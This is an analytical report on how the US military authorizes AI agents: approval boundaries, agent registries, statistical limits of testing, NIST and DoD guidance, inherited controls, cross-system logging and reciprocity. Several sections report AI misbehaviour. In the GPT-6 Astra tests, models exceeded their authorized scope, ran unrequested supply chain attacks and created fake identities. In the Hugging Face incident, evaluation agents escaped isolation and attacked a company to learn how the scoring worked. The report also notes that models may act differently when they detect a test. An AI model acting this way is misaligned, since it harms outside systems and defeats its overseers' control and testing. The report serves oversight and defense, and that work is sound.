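According to Carroll, using the same program for a different mission requires a separate ATO. By that standard, an agent that drafts convoy orders and one that summarizes minutes should not share an approval simply because they run on the same platform. A defender of the platform approval can reply that its mission is "unclassified staff work", which includes both, but an official who approved a mission that broad cannot have considered most of the particular ways an agent might do harm.

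Marine Corps guidance can support treating an agent as a separate system or as part of the platform it runs on. The January message requires any command that wants a "separate" generative AI capability to get approval from the Deputy Commandant for Information. Semper Admin Portal's *AI Governance and Approval*, a plain-language guide, not an order, counts "Deploying an AI agent for command-specific tasks" as separate, but does not count the use of GenAI.mil. An agent that a command builds on GenAI.mil for its own tasks appears to fit both categories. The deputy commandant's approval concerns duplication and compatibility and is distinct from an authority to operate, although the guide also lists the deputy commandant as the Corps' authorizing official for IT systems.

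Under DoD's "Assess Only" procedure, cybersecurity staff assess a component or service without giving it its own ATO. In guidance for acquisition teams, the DoD CIO says to use this procedure for internal or external services that involve systems or their components. It might suit an agent that adds one tool to an approved platform, though it is unclear whether DoD uses it that way.

### Three agents

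It seems right to treat an agent that summarizes a user's own files as a use of the platform rather than a new system. The agent reads what the user can already read and produces text for the user to check. Nobody would call it a new system if the user typed the same instructions into an ordinary chat window every morning, and saving those instructions under a name makes little difference to the risk.

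Sharing the agent weakens that argument somewhat. If its builder told it to ignore reports more than a week old, colleagues may rely on its summaries without knowing that it omits them. The files the agent can read also matter. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports a hypothetical example from Garrett Lee, a sales executive in Broadcom's Enterprise Security Group. An AI system has access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment information. A user asks which units will face readiness problems in the next 60 days, and the answer reveals a vulnerability that no single document contained. Lee's point is sound, although his group sells security products. An agent that reads only unclassified files can still produce something too sensitive for an unclassified platform. Its builder might therefore need a new decision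 about the information even though the software is unchanged.

An agent that writes to a logistics database is harder to treat as just another use of the platform, because the database lies outside the boundary and a wrong entry there affects people who have never used GenAI.mil. The official who approved a tool for drafting documents presumably considered leaked files and bad drafts, but probably not a vehicle record that wrongly shows 12 trucks as ready. The older approval still makes sense if the agent only proposes the entry and a clerk types it in. But if the agent makes the entry itself, the officials responsible for the platform and the database should at least decide whether their approvals cover it.

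Authorizing officials might conclude that existing approvals are enough. For example, a platform could come with an approved connection that lets agents update one field in one depot's records up to 50 times a day. An agent using this connection would be within the scope of the ATO, and a separate authorization would add little. The military is already working on agents for systems of this kind. The Marine Corps' *USMC GenAI Workshop Agenda* (2026), from March, lists a presentation on a "role-based agent" for GCSS-MC, the Corps' main logistics system, but doesn't indicate whether the agent can change records.

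Agents that call other agents complicate both positions. Suppose the movement office's agent can only read files, but it can send requests to a maintenance agent that can change records. In effect, the movement agent can change records too, so an official who looked only at the movement agent's own tools would underestimate the risk. The maintenance agent's owner might also give it a new tool without telling the movement office, whose agent would then become more powerful even though nobody there had changed it.

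Giving every combination of agents its own ATO is impractical. If 100 agents can all call each other, there are 9,900 possible pairs of caller and recipient and 970,200 possible chains of three different agents. What the agents can read and change together is more important than how many chains they can form. If they share one platform and can only read the user's own files, the number of chains hardly matters, because no chain can do more than read those files.

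The platform view is persuasive only when the official who approved the platform considered the kinds of data, tools and effects that an agent on it could have. It does not hold for an agent that gains a connection or effect the official did not consider, even if the agent took only ten minutes to build and has a single user. The Marine Corps' phrase "within the scope" allows for this distinction, but a clerk who has never seen the ATO cannot apply it. A platform owner can apply it for everyone by offering only tools that the approval covers.

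### The Agent Network

A project that DoD announced on 25 June 2026 will probably make these questions harder. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The CDAO leads the work with the combatant commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The network builds on Palantir's command-and-control technology and Lumbra's software for coordinating AI tools. The department says the network does not select or strike targets autonomously.

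DoD wants to offer agents through a common network so that units do not have to build stand-alone tools, according to MeriTalk. This could reduce duplication and give officials fewer products to examine. It also means one task can cross several authorization boundaries, because intelligence and operational systems commonly have different owners and authorizing officials.

Suppose an intelligence report describes a bridge as "possibly damaged". One agent reads the report and tells a second agent that the bridge is damaged. The second searches an operational system for units that planned to cross it, and a third drafts options for sending them along a more dangerous road. The intelligence system supplied the correct report, and the operational system supplied the correct list of units. The officials responsible for those systems could examine their records and find nothing wrong, because the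 mistake happened when one agent dropped the word "possibly" from its message to another.

DoD could put the whole chain inside one large boundary. One official would see the exchanges between agents and could require each message to carry the original wording and its source. But that official would need authority over systems with different managers, and a change to any of them could affect the approval. With several smaller boundaries, each official would have a more manageable system and could rely on agreements about the connections. Somebody would still have to test the complete chain, because the bridge error would not appear in a test of any one database.

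DoD's announcement does not specify which arrangement the department chose or who the authorizing officials are. DoD promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight", which could take place under either arrangement. Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network* reports that every project in this program has a single accountable leader and a monthly review by senior officials. That leader is responsible for delivering the project but does not necessarily have authority to accept risk for every system the project involves. Soldier Systems Daily's *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) relays a November announcement renaming the CDAO, which leads the program.

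### What an agent registry would record

An official needs to know which agents exist to determine what they can access. The Marine Corps hopes to begin using a registry of agents by the end of 2026, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Marine Corps Eyes AI Agent Registry to Rein in Shadow AI*. Christopher Clark, the Corps' AI lead, said it would track "who has what and who's using it". Hackathon participants are to help build the registry, which the Corps wants to use for audits and compliance checks and, ideally, to reduce the number of agents. Clark said Marines were building tools that can search their email, and that such an agent has access to everything its user does.

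The Corps has not published a list of fields, but *Portal Walkthrough*, a private guide to a commercial inventory of agents, gives an idea of what a basic registry contains. The inventory shows each agent's type, its owner and the region where it runs. Administrators can look for "orphaned" agents, whose owner field is empty or names a deleted user. These would be common in the military, where people change posts every few years and might leave behind a running agent that nobody else understands.

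An authorizing official would need each entry to identify the model and its version, the agent's current instructions, its tools and data connections, the account it uses, the ATO it relies on and the other agents it can call. With those entries, the official could find every agent that can change the maintenance database, including those that can do so only by calling another agent.

A registry of permissions does not show what an agent did. Mallory Sword Glenn of Okta, a company that sells identity software, told the same event that organizations need to see which agent acted at every step in a chain and which person was behind it. That requires a log of each action, linked to the agent's registry entry. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite images, plans to catalog agents so they are easy to find across the intelligence community and to monitor them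 continuously, according to its chief AI officer, Michelle Aten, in GovCIO Media & Research's *Agencies Accelerate AI Acquisition as Frontier Models Evolve*. If an agent behaved abnormally, the agency would withdraw it, rework it and deploy it again.

Withdrawing an agent could disrupt others. If 30 agents call the maintenance agent, removing it might stop their work or leave them relying on old data. A registry that includes the calls between agents would show which owners need a warning. The registry would work best if platforms created the entries automatically, because a Marine who writes a small email tool in a local coding environment may not think of it as an agent and may never register it.

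## What assessments can show about an agent's behavior

A complete registry would show what the movement office's agent can read, change and call, but not how often it drafts a wrong order. An assessor has to find that out by testing, and test results support weaker conclusions than most of the evidence in an authorization package.

Most of an assessment concerns controls. To check that the agent's account cannot change vehicle records, the assessor uses the account to request a change and sees whether the database rejects it. If it does, and nobody alters the settings, the database will reject the same request next month regardless of what the model outputs. To learn whether the agent handles contradictory vehicle reports correctly, the assessor can only give it some reports and count the mistakes. That count may not predict how the agent will handle next month's reports, because they will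 be different.

Suppose an agent's standing instructions forbid it to send anything to other commands. The assessor can read the instruction to confirm that it exists, but whether the agent follows it depends on how the model responds to everything else it reads. A network rule that blocks messages to other commands does not depend on the model. The official needs to know which kind of safeguard is in place, and can't tell if the package describes both as "restricted to own command."

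### What DoD's tailoring guide covers

The *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025) advises system owners and authorizing officials on applying the ordinary approval process to AI. Components can adapt the advice. The guide's second version is dated 14 July 2025.

The guide divides an AI system into a model and an infrastructure layer, which consists of the servers, storage and networks that host the model. Only the infrastructure needs an ATO. The model goes through the Assess Only procedure, and the findings go into the infrastructure's authorization package. They should cover the model's source and training background, the results of scans and cybersecurity tests, and a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components. If a scan finds a serious weakness in the infrastructure, administrators fix it and the developers then retest the model in case the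 fix has affected it.

An appendix suggests controls for each stage of a system's life. The table applies five of them to the movement agent.

| Control | What an assessor could establish | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The database refuses changes from the agent's account | Whether the agent picks the right trucks |
| Logging of privileged functions | The log records each such action and the account behind it | Whether anyone will notice a harmful action in time |
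| Output filtering | The filter blocks the kinds of output on its list | Whether a wrong order in the correct format gets through |
| Penetration testing | Whether the testers broke in | Whether attackers with other ideas could |
| Developer testing | How often the agent failed on the test tasks | How often it will fail on other tasks |

Another suggested control, "Predictable Behavior", concerns how a system responds to invalid input, such as a date in the wrong format. This definition, from NIST's catalog, is narrower than the test of an agent's conduct that the name suggests. A vehicle report with a misleading instruction hidden in it could be valid input, in which case the control would not cover it.

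The guide has no separate advice for agents, and some of an agent's parts do not clearly fit either of its two layers, the model and the hosting infrastructure. The guide describes a model as an algorithm and a data set. That description does not cover a clerk's instructions, the tools the clerk selected or the notes in the agent's memory, and these are not hosting infrastructure either. An assessor could follow the guide closely without reading the agent's instructions.

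DoD also states that authorizing officials "are not responsible for model performance", although performance figures should inform their decisions. That division of labor is reasonable when poor performance means a badly written summary, but when an agent can send orders, its error rate also serves as the frequency of a harmful event in NIST's risk tables. An official who left the error rate to the developers would have no basis for rating the risk.

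The guide does not specify how much evidence is enough. DoD acknowledges that no single standard fits every case and wants developers to work out with the authorizing official what each checkpoint must establish. The movement office and its official would therefore have to agree on a pass mark themselves. According to *Federal News Network*, David McKeown, then DoD's chief information security officer, called an earlier DoD overlay for AI "a little bit more vague about what to look for" than other overlays, but said it was a start.

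### NIST's unfinished overlays

A control overlay is a ready-made selection of controls, with added guidance, for a particular kind of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* announced in August 2025 that the agency would develop overlays for AI, including single-agent and multi-agent systems.

More than a year later, NIST does not appear to have released even a public draft of the agent overlays. As of 20 October 2026, the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still describes them as "proposed use cases". It offers two documents, the 2025 concept paper and a January 2026 annotated outline for predictive AI. NIST had aimed to issue its first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. The most recent change was a new project name, adopted after an executive order of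 29 September told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

According to its published plans, NIST intends to manage AI risks with methods similar to those for other software, by selecting controls from its catalog, modifying them and filling in values. This should work well for access and logging. For behavior, an overlay could likewise require a stated number of test runs on representative tasks. One of the concept paper's examples, according to ExecutiveGov, is an office assistant that creates calendar entries, and a number of runs adequate for that task would be far too low for convoy orders.

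### What a clean test proves

If an agent fails with probability *p* on each run and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After *n* such runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*.

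If an agent completes 300 test runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1%. An agent that fails on average once in every 100 tasks would still pass all 300 runs about one time in 20. The bound is the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with the result, not an estimate of the true rate, which could be one in a million.

The next table applies the rule to the movement agent at 1,000 tasks a day. The last column assumes a person takes one minute to check each test draft.

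| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Wrong orders a year at that rate | Hours to check the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 3,650 | 5 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 365 | 50 |
| 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 18 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 3 or 4 | 5,000 |
| 21 million | 1 in 7 million | 0.05 | 350,000 |

A two-month trial on live reports would give the office roughly the result in the third row. One person would need about two and a half years of checking to confirm the error rate of one in 100,000 used in the earlier examples. Software could check simple details, such as whether the destination exists, but a person would still have to judge whether the order made sense.

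A single failure in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%. The office might then rewrite the instructions and test again, which is sensible but makes a later result with no failures less convincing. If the office tries five versions, each with a true failure rate of 1%, there is about a 22% chance that at least one passes. An official should therefore ask how many versions the office tested and, ideally, see results from new tasks that were not used to choose the final version.

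The runs must also be independent. Running ten reports 30 times each gives 300 results but shows little about how the agent would handle an eleventh report. A test completed in one afternoon shows almost nothing about faults that occur only on occasional days but affect every task on those days. Ruling out a rate above one such day in 1,000 would take about 3,000 days without such a fault, or more than eight years.

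### When the job differs from the test

The bound applies only to tasks like those in the test. Suppose the movement agent makes no mistakes on ordinary reports but fails on one in ten tasks where two reports contradict each other. If contradictions affect one task in 1,000 during testing, the overall failure rate is one in 10,000, and a 300-run test has a 97% chance of showing no failures. In a crisis, contradictions might affect one task in five. The failure rate would then be one in 50, even though the agent had not changed. It therefore makes sense to test difficult cases separately and report a failure rate for each kind.

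DoD likewise calls for testing AI in an environment that represents real operations and includes an adversary. The 3/*n* bound does not hold against an adversary, who can look for the rare report that makes the agent fail and reuse it.

New tools can change how an agent behaves as well as how much harm it can do. An agent that can search only the shared drive may draft from an old vehicle report. If it can also search the maintenance database, it may follow a different sequence of steps and make errors that no earlier test could have produced. Similarly, a test in which the agent can only save drafts cannot show when it would send them if it could.

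A model may also behave differently when its input contains signs of a test, such as invented unit names or an unusually tidy problem. If the model works more carefully in those cases, the test understates the failure rate. The test could overstate the rate if the model takes actions against a simulated target that it would not take against a real one. More runs do not fix either problem, because the 3/*n* rule assumes failures arise in the same way in the test and on the job.

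A trial on live reports avoids most artificial cues. It is probably the best test available to the movement office, although it still differs from the real job because the send button is missing.

### The 2026 tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as a more capable successor to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that Astra is better at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope. According to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the security company Socket, OpenAI found that Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time and Astra 0%.

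The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, got a less favorable result in a different test. It gave a pre-release version of Astra cybersecurity work in a fully simulated environment, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (safeguards against misuse for hacking) switched off. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that Astra completed a software supply chain attack that nobody had requested, against targets outside its scope, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Socket adds that Astra created fake identities in some cases during independent evaluations described in OpenAI's documentation.

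These results can all be correct, because the tasks and safeguards differed. An official choosing between the two models would choose Astra based on OpenAI's scope test but Sol based on AISI's. The relevant result is from the test whose conditions more closely resemble the job, though neither test involved drafting movement orders.

AISI's test gave the model hacking work, used simulated targets, and ran a version other than the one OpenAI released, so its figure does not mean that a staff assistant on GenAI.mil would attack somebody in 29.2% of its sessions. The result is more relevant to Army Cyber Command, which is building agents to defend and attack networks and may well want a model with fewer restrictions on cyber work, but the command would still need to test its own configuration. For any military user, the result is a reason not to rely on a written scope as the only barrier, and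 not to assume that a newer model is safer in every respect.

According to the Astra system card, OpenAI's evidence also included a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding tool. That is a large test by the standards of the table above. A clean result on that many independent tasks would put the upper bound at one in 18,000, but that bound would apply only to coding work at OpenAI.

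In a separate AISI exercise, agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag, according to OpenAI. The prompt identified the networks they could attack and named several systems as out of scope. AISI gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and again switched off the cyber classifiers. Of the 19 events that AISI identified, two involved Sol and the others involved another company's models. SecurityBrief UK reports that AISI worked with the code-sharing site GitHub to remove what an agent had left there and notify the users it had affected.

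A failure rate can't be calculated from the nineteen events without the number of runs, and AISI stressed that the configurations were not commercially available. But people outside the test still had to deal with the consequences. AISI is now restricting internet access, adding real-time monitoring and redesigning its tests so that containment does not depend on how the model behaves. A military test range needs the same kind of containment, because approving an agent for testing can put other systems at risk before anyone has approved it for use.

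### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. These figures come from an August investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

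The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI was running the test, but according to its incident report, it did not discover that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, about a week after the attack. Many DoD offices would have fewer specialists watching their agents than OpenAI did.

The agents were communicating, so one agent's discovery could affect hundreds of others. The whole episode is therefore closer to one failed trial than to 700, and 700 out of 1,200 does not mean a failure rate of 58%. Likewise, if the agents could share information, 1,200 clean runs would not have supported the bound of one in 400 that the 3/*n* rule gives for independent runs.

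The incident shows that the isolation described in a test plan can fail in practice. An assessor should try to pass a message from one supposedly isolated agent to another and to reach an outside system from the test network. Both are ordinary checks of controls and, unlike tests of a model's behavior, give fairly definite results. The incident does not show that the movement agent would attack a company. That agent had no hacking task, and it lacks the means because it can only read a shared drive and save drafts.

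### AI that prepares the authorization package

DoD is also piloting AI agents that carry out compliance tasks and generate the documents required for the approval process itself, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*. Stanley, the head of the CDAO, said in mid-2026 that the process can take as long as two years, by which time software and AI models may be out of date. He described what the agents could do but gave no figures for their accuracy or the time saved.

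DoD's Software Fast Track program, which began in 2025, is another attempt to shorten the process. Vendors supply evidence about their software's security and supply chain, and officials who promoted the program expected AI tools to help review that evidence. Together, such efforts could lead to one AI system writing a package and another checking it, while an official sees mainly the result.

Carroll describes engineers who reformat the same evidence for different officials, and contractors who upload static documents that may be obsolete before anyone reads them. An agent that copies current settings and scan results from the system into the right form would save time and might make fewer mistakes than a tired engineer. Letting an agent write the explanation of how each control works would be riskier, because the model can produce a plausible paragraph about a backup procedure even if nobody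 performs the backups.

Suppose a package covers 400 controls and the agent describes eight of them wrongly. A reviewer who checks 40 at random has about a 57% chance of finding at least one error and will probably miss most of the eight. Linking each statement to a log, a setting or a test result would help more than asking the reviewer to read faster. A person could then check the source, and a simple program could flag every statement that lacks one.

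AI-written packages could also remove a clue that officials use now. Carroll reports that officials often lack deep knowledge of the systems they approve, so they treat complete and familiar documentation as a sign of a competent program. The sign is imperfect, but preparing a thorough package at least took some effort. Once software can produce one for any program in an afternoon, officials will learn very little about a system from how its package looks.

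Stanley said his office aims to get a product to 80%, find out what is broken, fix it and repeat. He was describing how the office develops technology in general, not setting an accuracy target for security documents. The approach can work for a draft memo that its author will read, but an authorization package needs an assessor who can find the other 20%, and such assessors are scarce.

### Continuous AI red teams

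A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. In her August 2026 brief, Carroll proposes that AI agents do this continuously throughout a system's life. A system would first have to meet a set of critical controls. After that, program offices and officials would stop treating the remaining controls in NIST's catalog as a checklist and rely on repeated, unannounced tests by AI. Programs would pay for these tests through a fixed share of their budgets or a separate line in their cost estimates.

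Carroll bases her argument on the shortage of people with the range of knowledge that a good assessment requires. Assessment methods vary from approval by phone to physical audits. Some assessors ask for documents about physical hardware when the software runs in a cloud, or do not understand containers, a common way to package programs. AI makes the problem worse, because some documents that assessors traditionally request have no meaningful equivalent for a model. She calls the result "compliance theater", in which people complete checklists without understanding the risks.

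Carroll acknowledges that AI red teams have their own problems. The tools make mistakes, and people may accept automated findings without enough scrutiny (automation bias) or stop thinking through problems that the tools appear to handle. She replies that assessors who depend on checklists they do not understand already have similar weaknesses, and she would retrain the compliance staff to supervise and audit AI tools.

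This reply is persuasive about the present system, but it does not show that the new one would be better. Carroll's study is qualitative and illustrates the proposal with a hypothetical drone program, so it contains no trial in which AI red teams outperformed human assessors. Twenty poorly trained assessors will at least sometimes overlook different things, whereas a single AI red team used across the department could overlook the same weakness in every system and give all the officials the same reassuring result.

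There is no agreed standard for judging such a team, either. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) used interviews and a workshop with experts to rank possible work on AI security. Specifications for high-quality red-teaming came second for cost-effectiveness, and protocols for assessing AI companies and systems came seventh for importance. Several of the researchers work for a company that sells red-teaming and assessments. They disclose this conflict, and RAND, a research organization, asked independent reviewers to consider it. The ranking is still consistent with Carroll's complaint that programs have to guess what an adequate assessment requires.

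The Hugging Face incident is more relevant to this proposal than to an agent that drafts orders, because an AI red team has offensive tools, access to working systems and a task that rewards breaking in. If it goes beyond its target, it may do the damage it was supposed to help prevent. Carroll wants skilled staff to build guardrails so that the red teams do not turn against the systems they test. Those guardrails would have to include limits on network access that hold even when the agents ignore their instructions.

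Unannounced tests are also difficult in practice because a red team wants defenders to respond as they would to a real attacker, but somebody on duty must be able to identify the test and stop it. Otherwise, the defenders may shut down a system that people need, or learn to dismiss strange activity as another exercise. One reason DoD gives for written agreements between connected systems is to keep defenders from mistaking an AI system's activity for an attack.

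AI red teams are most useful as a supplement to other evidence. If an AI red team finds a way into the maintenance database and a person confirms it, the finding is useful regardless of how the tool found it. A report of 10,000 failed attempts is much weaker evidence that the database is secure, because attempts by one model are not independent and a real attacker may try something else. An official could reasonably delay approval because of the confirmed weakness, but should not grant approval based on the failed attempts alone.

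An official can also measure how much the AI red team misses. A specialist could plant 20 faults in a copy of the system before the test, then count how many it finds. If it finds 18, the true detection rate for faults of that kind could still be from about 68% to 99%. This would take less expert time than assessing every system by hand, though the specialist can plant only kinds of faults that are already known.

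## Security controls and approvals borrowed from other systems

An office that builds an agent on a shared platform supplies only a small part of the agent's security. The movement office inherits the controls for guarding the data center, patching the servers and running the login service from common control providers, the organizations that operate safeguards for many systems. The office must supply system-specific controls itself, such as the rule that an officer reads every draft. Responsibility for a shared control, which NIST calls a hybrid control, is split between the provider and the office. For example, the platform may offer a setting that restricts who can open an agent, but the office has to enter the right names.

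Carroll lists firewalls, identity and access management, logging, patching and physical security among the safeguards that shared services run for military programs. Some of these services also run whole platforms that the government has already assessed and that programs can build on. The Air Force has Platform One, the Navy has Black Pearl, and Palantir sells a commercial equivalent called Foundry. These platforms inherit controls from the cloud services underneath them, so an agent may inherit a safeguard through two organizations.

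This arrangement saves a lot of work, but the office then relies on controls that other people can change. If a provider starts keeping logs for 30 days instead of a year, every system that relies on those logs has a weaker safeguard, and the offices that own those systems may not find out. Carroll describes programs that copy a cloud service's assessment into their own packages by hand. The copy goes out of date once somebody reassesses the service. Software could transfer the new results automatically, but government restrictions on access to the repositories hinder this.

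According to Carroll, providers generally favor established programs with stable, multiyear funding, and only some providers will upload evidence for a program to reuse. A staff office with a new agent and no dedicated budget would probably wait a while for help.

### One log entry, from the cloud to the agent

Suppose the movement office's agent has permission to update the maintenance database, and someone notices that a record wrongly shows 12 trucks as ready. The record was changed at 9:14 on a Tuesday. Several organizations have logs covering that minute, and each records a different part of what happened.

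The cloud provider's log shows that one of the platform's servers opened a connection to the database. The provider knows which customer rents the server but not which person or agent was using it. The platform's log shows which user was signed in, which agent was running and which tool it called. The agent's record, if the platform keeps one, contains the instructions the agent had at the time, the report it had just read and the model's request to change the database entry. The database's log contains the time, the new value and the account that made the change.

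Each of these logs could pass its own assessment, but an investigator has to match entries across them to find out what happened to the trucks. If the platform sends all its requests through one account, the timestamp may be the only link between entries. At ten requests a second, with clocks that may differ by up to two seconds either way, any of about 40 requests could have changed the record.

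A request number would link the logs if the platform attached it to every action and the database stored it. But neither the cloud provider nor the platform can make the database's owner store it. The agent's security plan may list logging as an inherited control, but somebody still has to arrange the link between logs.

US Cyber Command could require event logs to identify AI agents. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), a software instruction that took effect on 8 September, directs the command's leader to specify which event logs components must provide from cloud services and platforms. The provision does not list the required fields, so it is unclear whether the logs will have to identify agents.

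### Which of 400 controls assume a person?

Carroll writes that shared services can automatically satisfy more than 80% of the required controls for an application designed to run on one of these platforms. She gives no data for the figure, and an application designed for a different environment would presumably inherit less, but it is still a useful starting point. If an agent has a baseline of 400 controls and inherits exactly 80% of them, the platform and its providers cover 320 and the office must handle the other 80.

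The next table divides the 320 into groups. The numbers are invented, since the real division depends on the platform and the baseline.

| Inherited controls | Number | Do they assume a human user? |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, power and equipment | 60 | No |
| Servers, networks, encryption and patches | 110 | No |
| Backups and recovery | 50 | No |
| Staff screening and training | 30 | Yes, because an agent has no background to check and takes no courses |
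| Accounts and login | 35 | Yes, because they expect a person to present a card or password |
| Logging and review of activity | 35 | Yes, because they treat the account holder as the one who acted |

On these numbers, 100 of the inherited controls are based on the assumption that the user is a person. They may work well for staff, but an official cannot tell from the existing assessment whether they work for agents. Together with the office's own 80, that makes 180 controls that need attention, or 45% of the baseline instead of 20%.

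The platform owner can do most of this extra work once for all builders. If the platform gave every agent its own identity and recorded who started the agent, builders would inherit a control that covers agents.

A system can pass a login control that does not cover what an agent does after the login. Suppose an officer signs in at 8:00 with a smart card and a PIN. The platform stores a token, a piece of data that proves the officer signed in, and the agent uses it for the rest of the day. An assessor who tests the login will see the card and the PIN and correctly pass the control. At 12:30, while the officer is at lunch, the agent changes a record, and the database logs the change under the officer's name. A rule that locks the screen after 15 minutes of inactivity would not prevent this, because the agent keeps working.

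What the database can record depends on the account the agent uses:

| Account | What the database log shows | What an investigator still needs |
|---|---|---|
| The officer's own | The officer | Whether the officer or the agent made the change |
| One for the whole platform | The platform | Which agent acted, and for whom |
| One for each agent | The agent | Who gave the agent its task |
| The agent's, with the officer's identity attached | The agent and the officer | Any other agents that passed the task along |

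The user identification control in NIST's catalog requires a system to check for a valid login and to link each user's identity to the processes that act for that user. Under that wording, a single account for the whole platform is inadequate unless some other record makes the link. The gap is mostly in how people implement and test the control, because an assessor who has always tested it with human users may see no reason to test it with an agent.

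### Okta's claim about existing accreditation

Okta, an identity software company, announced that its product Okta for AI Agents - Core has a provisional authorization at impact level 5. The product keeps an inventory of agents, replaces permanent keys with short-lived credentials, streams logs to security staff and has a "kill switch" to deactivate an agent. Okta tells program offices that the identity system they have accredited for people now extends to agents, without "a new authorization boundary to defend."

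The claim is plausible if it is only about Okta's own software. Okta writes that organizations already running Okta for US Military can use the new product inside their existing level 5 boundary. An official who has accepted the login service for people would then need to review a new function in a familiar system, but would not need to draw a second boundary.

This does not mean that the agents themselves are covered. An identity service can confirm the movement agent's identity, but not that its instructions are sensible, that its tools are within the platform's ATO or that it will pick the right trucks. In its announcement, Okta also offers documents for the authorizing official to review, to "extend existing accreditation packages" to agent identity. The official therefore still has a decision to make, and might well decide that the change is small.

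The product can manage only the agents that somebody connects to it, so a homemade tool that uses an officer's saved password would not appear in the inventory. The maintenance database has a different owner, and if it stores only one account name per change, it will discard anything else Okta sends about the person behind the agent.

Okta published no test results with the announcement, but an office could test the claim in an afternoon. Two officers would each ask the same agent to change a record in a copy of the database, and then a second agent would ask the first to change another. Someone who had not watched would then use only the logs to try to identify the agent and the person behind each change. The office could also use the kill switch partway through a job and time how long the changes continue. An agent that makes 20,000 changes a day makes about 830 an hour, so it could do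 considerable damage if its credential stayed valid for an hour after deactivation.

### Inheriting a control and reusing an assessment

Inheritance and reciprocity both let an office avoid repeating work. An office that inherits a control relies on another organization to keep operating it, while an official who grants reciprocity relies on another organization's findings from assessing a system, and that organization may have no further role.

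Reciprocity is accepting another organization's security assessment, as when a Navy official accepts the Air Force's findings on an agent platform. Inheritance is relying on a security control that another system provides, as when a Navy office builds an agent on that platform and uses its login service. The Navy office loses a safeguard immediately if the login service stops working, but if the Air Force's assessors overlooked a weakness, the service may run smoothly for years while Air Force and Navy officials wrongly believe it is safe.

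DoD's 2024 playbook on reciprocity, which Carroll quotes, defines the term to include both agreements to reuse system resources and agreements to accept security assessments. In either case, the receiving official still has to decide whether the risk is acceptable for the new mission.

Reuse has gone furthest in cloud services. The General Services Administration's Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses an unclassified cloud service once against a common standard and puts the results in a shared repository for hundreds of agencies to use. For the military, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) issues provisional authorizations for cloud services, including those at level 5.

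A provisional authorization approves a cloud service before anyone has considered a particular use of it. DISA can assess how a cloud company separates its customers' data, but it can't know that a movement office will use the service to draft convoy orders. The office's authorizing official has to judge that use. A vendor that advertises a provisional authorization has passed an expensive assessment, but the buyer still needs an ATO for the system that will include the product.

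Reuse also depends on someone paying for the first assessment. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that agencies wanted new cloud services but did not want to sponsor them, because sponsorship meant hiring staff or contractors. Carroll cites this as a reason that companies with secure products may never get into FedRAMP.

### Seventeen years of instructions to share

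DoD had a reciprocity policy by July 2009, and its leaders have restated it ever since. In an October 2016 memo, Terry Halvorsen, then DoD's CIO, called reciprocity "the default" for systems the department had already deployed and told components to start from existing evidence. Federal News Network noted at the time that the government had been trying to achieve reciprocity for decades.

In May 2024, after complaints from industry, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed a one-page memo on reciprocity (DefenseScoop, 2024). The memo called reciprocity critical to delivering capabilities faster and pointed officials to the new playbook. Hicks would have had little reason to write it if reciprocity had been the default in practice since 2016.

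Congress has twice gone beyond encouraging the reuse of authorizations. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2023 wrote FedRAMP into law and established a "presumption of adequacy", under which one agency could accept another's cloud authorization. The idea dates from at least 2020, when ExecutiveGov's *House OKs FedRAMP Authorization Act* quoted Representative Gerry Connolly describing an "assumption of adequacy" in an earlier version of the bill. The law covers only unclassified cloud services, so it has limited use for military systems on the secret network.

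The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025 became law on 23 December 2024, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2025 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). Section 1522 requires the CIO to write a policy under which DoD officials must adopt the security analysis of a cloud-hosted product that another DoD official has approved, according to Carahsoft's *Modernizing the Department of Defense's Authorization to Operate Process For Agility*. The existing conditions carry over, and the product needs no further approval at the same classification level. An official who disagrees can take the case to the CIO or a designated deputy.

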